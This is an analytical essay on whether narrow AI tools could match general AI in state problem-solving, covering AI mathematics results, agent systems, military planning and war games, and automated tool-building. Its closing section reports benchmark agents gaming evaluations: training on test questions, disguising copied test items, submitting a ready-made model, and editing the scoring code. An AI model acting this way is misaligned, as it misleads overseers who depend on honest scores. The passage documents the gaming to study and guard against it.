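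For comparison, nine experts who spent a week on each of the 4,000 problems would need 36,000 working weeks, or about 750 years of work. A state could fund that for a few problems it already knows are important, but not for thousands when fewer than one in ten will yield anything and nobody knows which. So even if Wood is right that a group of specialists could have found the proof, the general system has a large advantage, because it can work on every problem on the list as thoroughly as people work on only a few.

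### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things until one worked. If that were all AI could do, most of its apparent insight across fields would be trial and error, and a narrow search program might do as well.

In August 2026 this looked plausible. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that almost all of the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved with examples or counterexamples. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), by the mathematician Suvrit Sra, collects more than 15 other counterexamples found with GPT Pro. It also argues that such results are to be expected, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. But since the collection consists of counterexamples,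 it can't show what share of AI results are of this kind.

Gowers already doubted the simple version, because much of the work in any proof is finding something, such as a stronger statement that is easier to prove, so the two kinds of problem can't be cleanly separated. His tentative explanation was that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts, while people were still better at studying a problem in depth until it made sense.

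Later counts don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. Counterexamples made up 78 of OpenAI's 372 results in October, or 21%. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months during the wave of AI results, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

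There is more support for a different pattern, in which AI succeeds by applying or combining existing methods. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) noted in July that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that none had required a new theory. At least one of the October results was similar. In that paper, OpenAI's model proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had never managed to prove. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. If AI is especially good at combining existing methods, a state without general AI is at a disadvantage, because combining methods from different places is difficult for a collection of separate specialist tools.

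### The daydreaming question

A year before these results, people were asking why language models had made no such connections. Dwarkesh Patel argued that a person who had read as much as a model would surely have noticed a few. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) suggested that models miss such connections because they don't learn from experience after their training ends and don't think between requests. People do both, and an idea about an old problem sometimes comes to them while they are doing something else.

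Gwern proposed a loop to imitate this. A program would pick two concepts at random and ask a model to look for a connection between them. A second model would score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the program would add the best ideas to the pool for future pairings. Gwern guessed that this "daydreaming tax" might make a system up to 20 times as expensive to run, because nearly all pairs would produce nothing useful.

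The 2026 results showed that models could make important connections without any of this. The unit distance proof came from a single attempt by a general-purpose model, with no loop for pairing random ideas. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that almost all of its October results came from one agent and one prompt. But in both cases OpenAI's staff chose the problems, while the essay was about connections that nobody knows to ask for.

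Random pairing may be cheap enough to try now. Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs, and at one cent each a state could examine them all for $500,000. But if the scoring model let through 1% of the useless pairs, people would have half a million bad ideas to check. Checking the fish oil idea meant running a trial on patients, but in mathematics a computer can often do the checking. 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a full proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

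### Linking specialist systems

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that divides work between specialised agents. *Robin* (2025) describes how the system looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Some agents search and summarise scientific papers, while another, Finch, analyses experimental data. Robin combines their output to propose experiments, which people carry out in a laboratory.

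Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and suggested using a family of drugs called ROCK inhibitors. People tested some candidates on cells, Finch analysed the results, and Robin used them to propose another round. The most effective drug they tested was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Nobody had told Robin to connect these drugs with this disease. But the two were already closely linked, because researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form and for other retinal disorders. The experiments used cells, so they don't show that the drug helps patients.

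Each of Robin's agents has a limited job, and the discovery came from linking them, but they all run on general language models. FutureHouse gave the models different instructions and tools, much as a company might hire several graduates with the same education and put them in different departments. Robin therefore shows that one agent doesn't have to do everything, but it can't show that a portfolio of narrow tools would have been enough. It also depended on human specialists, because Finch needed carefully written prompts from experts to give reliable results.

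Comparing the cases makes it clearer what has to be general:

| Case | Who set the problem | How the outside knowledge arrived | What made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil and Raynaud's | Swanson | Swanson read both sets of papers | A person |
| Problems on InnoCentive | Companies | Outsiders volunteered | People from other fields |
| Unit distance | OpenAI's staff | The model had it from training | One general model |
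| Dry macular degeneration | FutureHouse's staff | Agents searched the literature | Several agents built on general models |

In every case, a person or a general model recognised that knowledge from one place solved a problem in another. Narrow tools can propose candidate links, as Arrowsmith does, and test them. Google's ERA, which writes scientific software, has paired known methods within one field. But somebody or something with a broad understanding has to judge whether a link makes sense. Without general AI, people would have to do that.

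The fields in the mathematical evidence are also closer together than the word "distant" suggests. Geometry and number theory share a language and a standard of proof, and a single tool built for research mathematics could cover both. It would be very broad for a specialist tool, but it wouldn't need any information about medicine or trade. A state could cover many useful connections with a few such tools, one for each large area of knowledge. The state would still have to rely on people for links between those areas, such as the one between plastic-eating bacteria and a failing power line.

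A ministry could also organise its people better than mathematics did. Litt thinks the unit distance result should make mathematicians uncomfortable, because it suggests that the incentive to specialise has led them to miss good science. The ministry could circulate its unsolved problems in plain language to every other department, and pay a few people to read them even when nothing seems relevant to their field. It could also give some of them the job of assuming that the official view is wrong. This is cheap compared with a general agent, though it would cover far fewer problems.

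Once someone has found a connection, specialists elsewhere can use it. Within days of the unit distance announcement, mathematicians were solving other problems with related techniques, and four of them, including Bloom, later disproved a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. They could do this because OpenAI had published the proof. But a rival that found a connection with military value would probably keep it secret.

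## Who notices a strategy that no tool was built to find?

An organisation that answers questions well can still fail if nobody asks the right one. In late 1999 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, analysed messages linked to three men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials rightly suspected that at least two of them were part of a plot. The NSA's database held enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but the agency saw its job as answering requests from others, such as the CIA, and nobody requested a search. Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar flew to Los Angeles in January 2000 and took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

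*Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, compares US government agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. A state with a hundred narrow tools could easily end up with no one coordinating them either.

Most planning tools search a fixed set of actions. AlphaGo, for example, considers only legal Go moves. A really new strategy uses actions outside that set, so the tool can't find it until somebody adds them.

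### Trucks, phone networks and cheap drones

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones to attack bombers and other military aircraft at airfields deep inside Russia. One of the bases, Belaya, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones could fly less than 20 kilometres, according to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute.

*How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this was possible. Agents smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on ordinary cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who reportedly didn't know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, and pilots outside Russia flew the drones using Russia's mobile phone networks.

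The security service says it hit 41 aircraft. A US estimate was 20 hit, including 10 destroyed. The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, so the 117 that took off cost at most $117,000. Each radar plane at the Ivanovo base costs about $350 million.

No tool for haulage, phone networks or drones would have proposed this plan, in which the planners treated the distance to the target as something they could change. A haulage tool finds good routes for whatever cargo it is given, and a network tool keeps calls connected. A drone design tool might have tried to increase the range, but it would have needed to multiply it by more than 200. A tool for choosing weapons might have done worst, because a sensible first step is to discard every weapon that can't reach the target.

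People came up with the plan using fairly ordinary tools. CSIS thinks AI probably helped keep the drones stable and may have helped pilots aim, but credits the success mainly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics. One service already had most of the necessary knowledge, which helped. In the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, its head, Vasyl Maliuk, says agents set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and used its trucks to carry normal cargo as cover. The service's experience of fighting smugglers helped it get banned equipment across the border.

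The basic idea was also very old. A NATO admiral, Pierre Vandier, called the operation a Trojan horse reinvented with modern technology. This suggests that planners in a state without a general agent could look for such strategies by pairing old tricks with new technologies. A list of 50 tricks and 100 technologies would give 5,000 pairs, and one person spending ten minutes on each would finish in about half a working year.

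But this is a single case, famous because it worked. Nobody knows how many equally good plans people have missed, or whether a general agent would have found this one. The case also shows a drawback of relying on people in different fields to share ideas. Only a few people knew the detailed plan, and a ministry that circulated such a problem to every department would risk warning the enemy.

### Imagined, but not followed up

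The 9/11 Commission blamed the attacks partly on failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. But several officials had imagined something close to what happened.

In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a business jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send fighters, but the pilots would need the president's rules on when to shoot, and there was no procedure for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among the main possibilities, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped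 it as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject, a war in Korea.

So the government had the idea, but nobody was assigned to work out what it implied. Clarke told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, because officials were receiving tens of thousands of warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. If a general agent had suggested the same attack in 1999, its suggestion might have been treated the same way. An agent would have been more useful for following up the warnings and searching the NSA's database without waiting for a request. But it would have needed access to the agencies' files, which they were reluctant to share even with one another.

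The American and Russian defenders made a similar mistake. US air defence planners practised against hijacked planes but assumed they would come from overseas, which would leave time to identify and intercept them. Russia relied on distance from Ukraine to protect its remote bases. Both attacks began inside the target country, so a superhuman tool for spotting threats at the border would have missed them.

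### Could a state train a tool for strategy?

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) gives a reason to doubt that a state could add a strategy tool to its portfolio as it would a tool for any other task. He distinguishes systems that do well because developers optimised them for each task from systems that can understand new tasks with little or no task-specific training. Developers can build the first kind when a task comes with plenty of data. Jobs such as running a company lack that data, so a system that did them well would have to use skills it had learned from other tasks.

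There is little data on major strategic decisions. As a rough estimate, 500 large companies making two such decisions a year each would produce 25,000 in 25 years. A Go program can play far more games than that against itself, and every game has a clear result. Each company decision happened only once, and nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Wars between major powers provide even fewer examples.

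The same shortage could also hold back general systems. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Knight Lee, 2024) argues that the only way to judge long-term strategy is to let a system make a decision and wait years to see whether it achieved its goals. Developers can't train a system this way, but they can quickly check whether a machine it designed works. Humans evolved for hundreds of thousands of years under pressure to judge what would get them killed, and under much less pressure to be good engineers. Knight Lee compares engineering with mental arithmetic. Most of us can't add two seven-digit numbers in our heads, even though our brains may do more computation than a very large computer.

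In a comment on the post, Seth Herd objected that people learn wisdom mainly from stories of other people's successes and failures rather than from their own long experiments, and that an AI can read far more such stories than a person can. Knight Lee replied that these stories are a biased sample, because people pass on the surprising ones and leave out details that don't fit their beliefs. Many people know a lot of history without being wise about new situations.

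Ngo and Knight Lee agree that feedback is scarce but disagree about how much skill carries over from tasks where it is plentiful. Training a model on mathematics can improve it in other subjects, but those subjects also have questions with known answers. If Knight Lee is right, early general agents will have their smallest advantage in the area where the objection to narrow tools depends on a large one. Even then, a rival could combine an agent that is good at engineering with human strategists.

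### What AI planners have done so far

The US Air Force has tested AI planners in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second trial, people and AI tools planned strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so catching them would take some expertise.

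The third trial, in September 2025, had more varied problems, such as investigating a strange radio signal or protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*: reviewers judged 97% of the best AI tool's plans workable, compared with 48% of the plans made by people. People took about 19 minutes, and the AI tools were up to 90% faster.

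The contest wasn't quite fair. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately gave the human planners unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One planner had only two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them. Producing plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching a plan that forces can carry out.

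Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the tools generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. But the organisers chose the problems and supplied the lists of equipment, so the tools combined what they were given rather than proposing new kinds of action. A planner like this could have considered a haulage company in Chelyabinsk only if somebody had put one on its list.

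The DASH results are still good news for a state with only narrow tools. Companies built these planners for one kind of job, so the state could own them too.

Language models have also played war games, which test a wider range of political and military choices. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models bluffed, reasoned about what their opponents believed, and considered their own reputations.

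The models decided when to bluff without instructions, but the rules already made bluffing possible by requiring a signal and an action that didn't have to match. No model ever chose the options on the ladder for giving in or withdrawing, even when it was losing badly. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, which allows roughly 4 × 10²³ sequences of actions, but every sequence consists only of actions that Payne put on the ladder.

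In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as students who had taken part in four crisis exercises. The players chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, each from a list of three to six. In the first round, each model matched the students' choices between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random picking would give. The students' choices weren't necessarily right, so low agreement doesn't mean that the models played badly.

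The models in that study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. They wrote little about outwitting an opponent, which Payne's models discussed constantly. The two studies used different model versions and different games, so the contrast may be due as much to the games as to the models.

Other studies also limit models to preset options. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 27 preset actions. Preset options make the results easy to score, whereas an invented move needs an umpire to decide what happens next. These studies therefore can't show whether general models are good at inventing strategies. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture chose an approach that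 experts had neglected, but OpenAI's staff had given it the problem.

A state could test this ability more directly by describing a real problem to a general agent and to several teams of officers, without giving them a list of options. Umpires who didn't know which plans came from the agent would then count the workable plans that used something nobody had thought of as an asset.

### A brilliant plan still has to be carried out

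Some specialists in international security doubt that better strategy would be decisive. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that enemies in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. If an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender tosses a coin to choose which one to guard, even the cleverest attacker will run into the guard half the time.

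Weisiger's main historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans misled the Allies about where the main attack would come, but French and British generals could have surrounded the attacking army if they had realised sooner and moved their forces. A general AI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. It might also find the easiest route through a prepared defence, but Weisiger expects that route to be "far from free".

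The argument about unpredictability is strongest when both sides know the options. An unforeseen strategy is like a third road missing from the map of a defender who knows of two and can guard only one. An attacker who takes it gets through every time until the defender finds out about it. After that, the defender stops a third of the attacks instead of half. So a new strategy is worth most on its first use, but it can keep some value by giving the defender more to cover. The defender can also copy the strategy or pay for more guards.

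Execution also takes time. Ukraine's operation took more than 18 months to prepare. If planning had taken three of those months, an agent that planned instantly would still have left more than 15 months of preparation. The agent might have saved more time by helping with problems along the way, such as keeping the drones charged through a Siberian winter, but it couldn't have driven the trucks or quickly built up a haulage company's reputation. Operations can also go wrong for reasons no planner controls. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Ukraine meant to hit a fifth base, but the munitions exploded on the way there.

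The political scientist James Fearon is even more doubtful about the most extreme case, a surprise attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons. He argues in his paper in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that such an attack would be extremely complex and impossible to test in advance. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random or disconnect important computers from outside networks. A plan with a 95% chance of success is useless if failure means losing several cities.

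Weisiger and Fearon asked whether general AI would let a state dominate its rivals. Their arguments are less reassuring about smaller surprises that could still badly hurt a state. The airfield attack didn't defeat Russia, but Russia lost aircraft it can't easily replace, because factories no longer make some of the models.

### Making imagination routine

The Commission said the US government had to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". This sounds like a contradiction, but US intelligence had already worked out a method in the decades after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and used it mostly against the Soviet Union. The Commission described its four steps and what happened to each of them before September 2001:

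| Step | What it would have meant for aircraft used as weapons | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Think how an enemy might attack | Plan the attack as al-Qaeda would, and see that it needs suicide attackers who can fly large jets | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did no such analysis |
| Choose warning signs | Possible terrorists learning to fly airliners or trying to buy flight simulators | The Center drew up no list |
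| Look for the signs | Ask agencies to report them | The FBI noticed suspicious flight students in Arizona and Minnesota, but the reports had no effect on warnings |
| Prepare defences | Harden cockpit doors and train crews for a new kind of hijacking | The FAA reacted to specific threats only |

The Commission concluded that these methods hadn't failed, because nobody had really tried them on al-Qaeda except to assess the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

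The first row describes the work of a *red team*, a group that plans as an enemy would. This work takes imagination, so a state without general AI would have to use people. Narrow tools can do much of the rest. For example, once somebody has named flight training as a warning sign, a simple program can search every report for it. In August 2001, CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but no red team had told them why this might matter.

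*Horizon scanning* is a regular search for early signs of something new, before there is a list of signs to look for. The difficulty is the number of false alarms. If officials receive 100,000 warnings in a year, ten people can divide them up and spend ten minutes on each. Suppose ten of the warnings are real, and the readers spot nine of these but also flag 1% of the rest. They will pass on nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. A red team of five people could then spend a week on each flagged warning, working out what the plotters would have to do next. Covering them all in a year would take about 20 such teams.

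In this example the whole job needs about 110 people, which any large state can afford. A general agent could do the same reading much faster and also look into the other 99,000 warnings, where it might find the tenth real one. It would be most valuable if the attack were only weeks away.

War games can show whether a plan or a defence would work, but the state has to let the players surprise it. If players may choose only from a list, the game has the same limit as the experiments on language models. The organisers could instead let players try anything and have an umpire judge the result. They could also keep a few scenarios that the planners consider unrealistic, like the one about the Pentagon. Somebody must also be responsible for fixing the gaps a game reveals, since the one Clarke's exercise found in 1998 was still a problem three years later.

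The US Air Force plans to use AI for both sides in its war games, which would allow many more games. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes the Air Force's head of analysis, Eliahu Niewood, as saying that the same tools "apply equally well" to the enemy. But if one model plays both sides, the enemy may overlook the same things as the defender. Niewood also says that adversaries may think differently and that the Air Force doesn't really know how to model the confusion of war. Including some human players on the enemy side, preferably from outside the armed forces, would help with both problems.

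Leaders also need to hear about unusual options. The Commission was struck by the "narrow and unimaginative menu" of actions against al-Qaeda that officials offered to Presidents Clinton and Bush. It found no sign that anybody had offered Clinton an intermediate option between firing missiles from a distance and invading Afghanistan, such as sending a small force to gather intelligence there.

None of this guarantees success. The 9/11 Commission warned that hindsight makes the important clues look obvious, and doubted that putting Hazmi and Mihdhar on a watchlist would have been enough to prevent the attacks. A state also has to set up its red teams before it needs them. The Counterterrorist Center created a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, but struggled to find about ten analysts for it, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September, the day before the attacks.

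## How fast can AI build a new specialist tool on request?

Scientists have often spent years building a single specialised program. Once somebody has noticed a problem and worked out what kind of tool would help, AI can now do much of the building in hours or days, provided that a computer can measure how good each attempt is.

### From a request to a working tool

Suppose a health ministry wants to forecast how many people with COVID-19 its hospitals will admit. Building the tool takes five steps:

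1. State the task. The tool must predict each region's admissions for this week and the three weeks after it.
2. Define a score, so that a computer can tell a good forecast from a bad one.
3. Gather data, in this case past admissions.
4. Generate candidates. A person or an AI writes many versions of the program and keeps improving the ones that score well.
5. Test the best version on held-out cases, such as later weeks that the builder never used. Otherwise a program could do well just by memorising the old data.

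The second step is harder than it looks, because if a forecast only had to give a range containing the true number, the program could always answer "between zero and a million". A common score therefore penalises wide ranges as well as misses. For an 80% range of 100 to 150 admissions, the penalty starts at 50, the width of the range. If hospitals then admit 160 people, 10 above the range, the score adds ten times that miss, for a total of 150. With a multiplier of ten, forecasters do best, on average, by giving the 80% range they believe.

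In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) call a job like this a *scorable task*, meaning one that software can solve by maximising a measurable score. They argue that almost every branch of science and engineering is full of such tasks, and that the software for them is slow to write.

### A program that writes programs

Their system, which Google later named Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), automates the fourth step. The user supplies a description of the task, the data, the scoring method and, optionally, an idea from a research paper. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs and scores it. A search procedure then picks one of the existing versions, and the model rewrites it to try to raise the score. The procedure favours versions that scored well but sometimes picks ones it has rarely chosen, so it can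 return to an earlier version when newer ones stop improving.

*Nature* published the final version under the same title in May 2026 (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026). Its supplement describes one of these searches, where the task was to label every pixel of a satellite image with a type of land cover. The score measured how well the labelled areas overlapped with the correct ones, with 1 being perfect. The first program that worked scored 0.23. The 49th version reached 0.76 after switching to a better neural network, and the 102nd reached 0.79. The next 900 or so versions added only about 0.02.

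ERA's most impressive result is in biology. Laboratories measure which genes are active in individual cells, but differences in their equipment and methods also affect the data. Before biologists can combine datasets, a program has to remove these effects without removing real differences between cells. Nearly 300 tools exist for this, and a public leaderboard compares some of the best on 13 measures.

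ERA produced 87 methods, and 40 of them beat everything on the leaderboard. The researchers ran the search on a separate dataset, so ERA couldn't tailor its programs to the leaderboard's 1.7 million cells.

Many of the 87 were combinations. The researchers had ERA try to combine the strengths of each of the 55 possible pairs of 11 methods. In 24 cases the result beat both of the original methods, and in another 22 it beat one of them. Weitzman's problem of having too many pairs to test doesn't arise with so few methods, and a computer scored every attempt. ERA's best program, which scored 14% higher than the best published method, was also a combination. ERA had been asked only to implement an existing method that matches each cell with similar cells from every laboratory, but its 429th attempt added another existing method, which corrects for overall differences between laboratories.

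In public health, the researchers compared ERA's forecasts with those from a hub coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The hub combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams into an official one that is usually hard to beat. The researchers tested ERA retrospectively on the 2024–25 season, in 14 rounds. In each round, ERA chose a program using six weeks of data and then forecast from the next three. Its average score was 26, against 29 for the official forecast, where lower is better.

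This advantage of about a tenth wasn't consistent. In three weeks of April 2025, ERA's standard program scored 14.39, worse than the official forecast's 12.85. A program that combined two of the expert teams' methods beat both with 11.63. It had ranked second in the six weeks before, so a ministry would have had some reason to pick it. But the whole test was retrospective, and a ministry would want to see the programs do well in a live season before relying on them.

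### What the reviewers thought

*Nature* also published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies as a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer pointed out that five of the six tasks were about prediction, so the results mainly showed skill at engineering and optimisation rather than scientific discovery. This reviewer still recommended against publication after the first revision. The researchers then changed "superhuman" performance to "expert-level" in the introduction, and dropped the claim that their software for forecasting time series was state of the art. They had compared it with a leaderboard from May 2025, and stronger competitors had appeared since.

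Another reviewer thought most of the gains in biology were minimal, and would have been more impressed by a completely new approach than by a combination of old ones. Novelty matters less to a government with an urgent problem, such as needing a better forecast within days.

### Hours for some tools, months for others

The time a search takes depends mostly on how long each candidate program takes to run. According to the researchers' replies to the reviewers, scores stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 candidates. Combining this with the average running times in the supplement gives a rough estimate of how long each search would take if one computer ran the candidates one after another:

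| Tool | Minutes per candidate | 300 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 admissions | 1.2 | 6 hours | 20 hours |
| Difficult integrals | 1.5 | 8 hours | 25 hours |
| Combining single-cell data | 8.0 | 40 hours | 6 days |
| Land cover in satellite images | 16.4 | 3 days | 11 days |
| Time series from many fields | 53.3 | 11 days | 37 days |
| Activity in a zebrafish's brain | 192.2 | 40 days | 133 days |

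These times leave out the minutes the language model spends writing, but a state could run many candidates at once. With 20 computers, the longest search would take about a week instead of 133 days, if it worked nearly as well in parallel. It might work slightly worse, because each new version would have fewer earlier results to build on. The programs for the zebrafish task were slow because each one had to train a neural network to predict the activity of more than 70,000 brain cells. They ran on the Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor from 2018, so newer hardware would also shorten the search.

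The table also leaves out the work people did. Some of the researchers spent about six months developing ERA on data science competitions before they tried it on science. A state would have to do this only once, since ERA then needed no major changes for the six tasks. Other work has to be repeated for each new tool. For the integrals, the researchers wanted to improve a standard program that sometimes gives wrong answers. They needed examples where it fails and the right answer is known, and checking each one by hand limited them to 38. They held out half of these for testing. The old program had failed on all 19 held-out integrals, and the new one got 17 of them right to within 3%.

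Defining the score can take longer still. Aygün and colleagues say that in a new area of science this takes a lot of expertise and creativity, and that users have to revise the score when a program does well on it but misses the real goal. ERA doesn't do this for them. According to Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software*, the user has to supply "a well-defined problem and a means of evaluation".

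GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze and patrol programs during a game, but immediate feedback on whether its predictions were right helped. People who use ERA have to set up that feedback themselves.

### Ten hours to train a model

ERA's users had prepared the data and the score. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more of the job. Each agent gets a small language model that has had no post-training, a test to prepare it for, and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. The agent has to find its own training data and choose its own methods. According to Epoch AI, it gets no starter code and no human help. The researchers used four small models and seven tests, for 28 combinations.

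In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a small Google model to write short programs. The model scored 0% at the start. The agent found about 200,000 training examples online and set the model to train on all of them twice, but the training ran out of time after almost six hours, with 38% of it done. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and raised the score to 29%. Another round with 30,000 examples raised it to 37%. Using the agent cost $4.62, and ten hours on the processor cost up to $30. For comparison, the makers' own post-trained versions of the four small models average 71.5% on this test.

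Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in March 2026 across all 28 combinations. The models it trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the makers' versions. The untrained models scored 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in front of each question, so much of what the agents taught them was how to answer in the right format.

Agents did best at function calling, which means turning a request in ordinary language into a correct command for another program. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's model to score 89% on this test, while the version Google trained itself scored 67%. The comparison favours the agent, because Google was building a model for general use and the agent was training for only one test. But a state ordering a narrow tool wants that kind of specialisation. Encouragingly, ten hours on one processor were enough, while makers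 typically use thousands of processor-hours.

However, 89% was one of the best results. The same agent averaged only 31% on function calling over all its runs, while Opus 4.6 averaged 76% and the makers' versions averaged 85%. But a state could run several agents and keep the best model, and at about $35 per attempt, it could afford hundreds of attempts.

Agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%. About six months later, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high. A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent.

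More time didn't always help. Agents given one hour instead of ten scored 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and many agents quit after two or three. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

### Data and a good starting point

Opus 4.5 could download 200,000 programming examples because millions of people write programs and many share their work. An unforeseen problem may have no public data. If so, the state has to collect its own, and an agent can't speed up collection much if the evidence is in hospital wards or on top of poles.

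Builders also depend on what their starting model can already do. In ten hours of training, Opus 4.6 raised a small model's score on function calling (writing commands correctly) from 1.5% to 76%, but its score on competition mathematics only from 1.7% to 5%. Ten hours is apparently not enough to make a small model good at difficult mathematics. Two of ERA's three best programs for satellite images also started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

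The model that does the building also matters. Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1% on PostTrainBench, while Qwen3 Max averaged 7.4% with the same software around it and often stopped without producing a working model. But the builder doesn't have to be the best model available. ERA's results came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model from 2025. The researchers found that the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, but not enough to justify the cost.

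A state can build a good tool quickly when it has a way to score the tool's results, plenty of data and a suitable model to start from. Forecasting a known disease meets all three conditions. For a new disease, the state might have a clear score but almost no data, and for a strange pattern of power cuts it might lack a score as well.

### High scores from useless tools

An agent told to raise a score may do so without building what its user wanted. PostTrainBench forbids agents to train on the test questions, because a model that has memorised the answers may be no better at anything else, but some agents did it anyway. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. It wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit, which means fitting particular examples so closely that the result doesn't carry over to others.

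Others were harder to catch. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test into its training data and changed the function names but not the logic. In another run, it studied which questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 tried repeatedly to train a model, got only unusable results, and handed in the makers' finished version instead. In an early trial, an agent edited the software that calculated the scores.

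Rank and colleagues used another language model to check the agents' work, and replaced the score of any run that broke the rules with the untrained model's score. The checker flagged 12 of the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, more than any other agent in that audit. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations and averaged 21.6%, almost as much as Opus, so an agent could do well without cheating.

The 89% result warrants some caution for the same reason. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling test, apparently because the website that hosts the questions labels them as training data. The 89% run must have passed the inspection to keep its score, but the researchers admit their inspector can make mistakes.

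A state can prevent the simplest of these failures by never giving the builder the final test. ERA's researchers did this, and also read the winning programs to check that they deserved their scores. They say that reading a program takes much less time than inventing it. The reader must still be an expert, though, and a state that orders fifty tools in a week may not have enough experts to read them all.

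A secret test doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. One reviewer worried that when there is little COVID-19, a program could score well by always predicting a low number. The researchers responded with plots showing that the programs' forecasts followed real rises and falls. The biology leaderboard has a problem that is harder to fix. Its cell-type labels come partly from other computer models, so a program may be rewarded for agreeing with those models when they are wrong, and nothing would steer ERA away from such programs.

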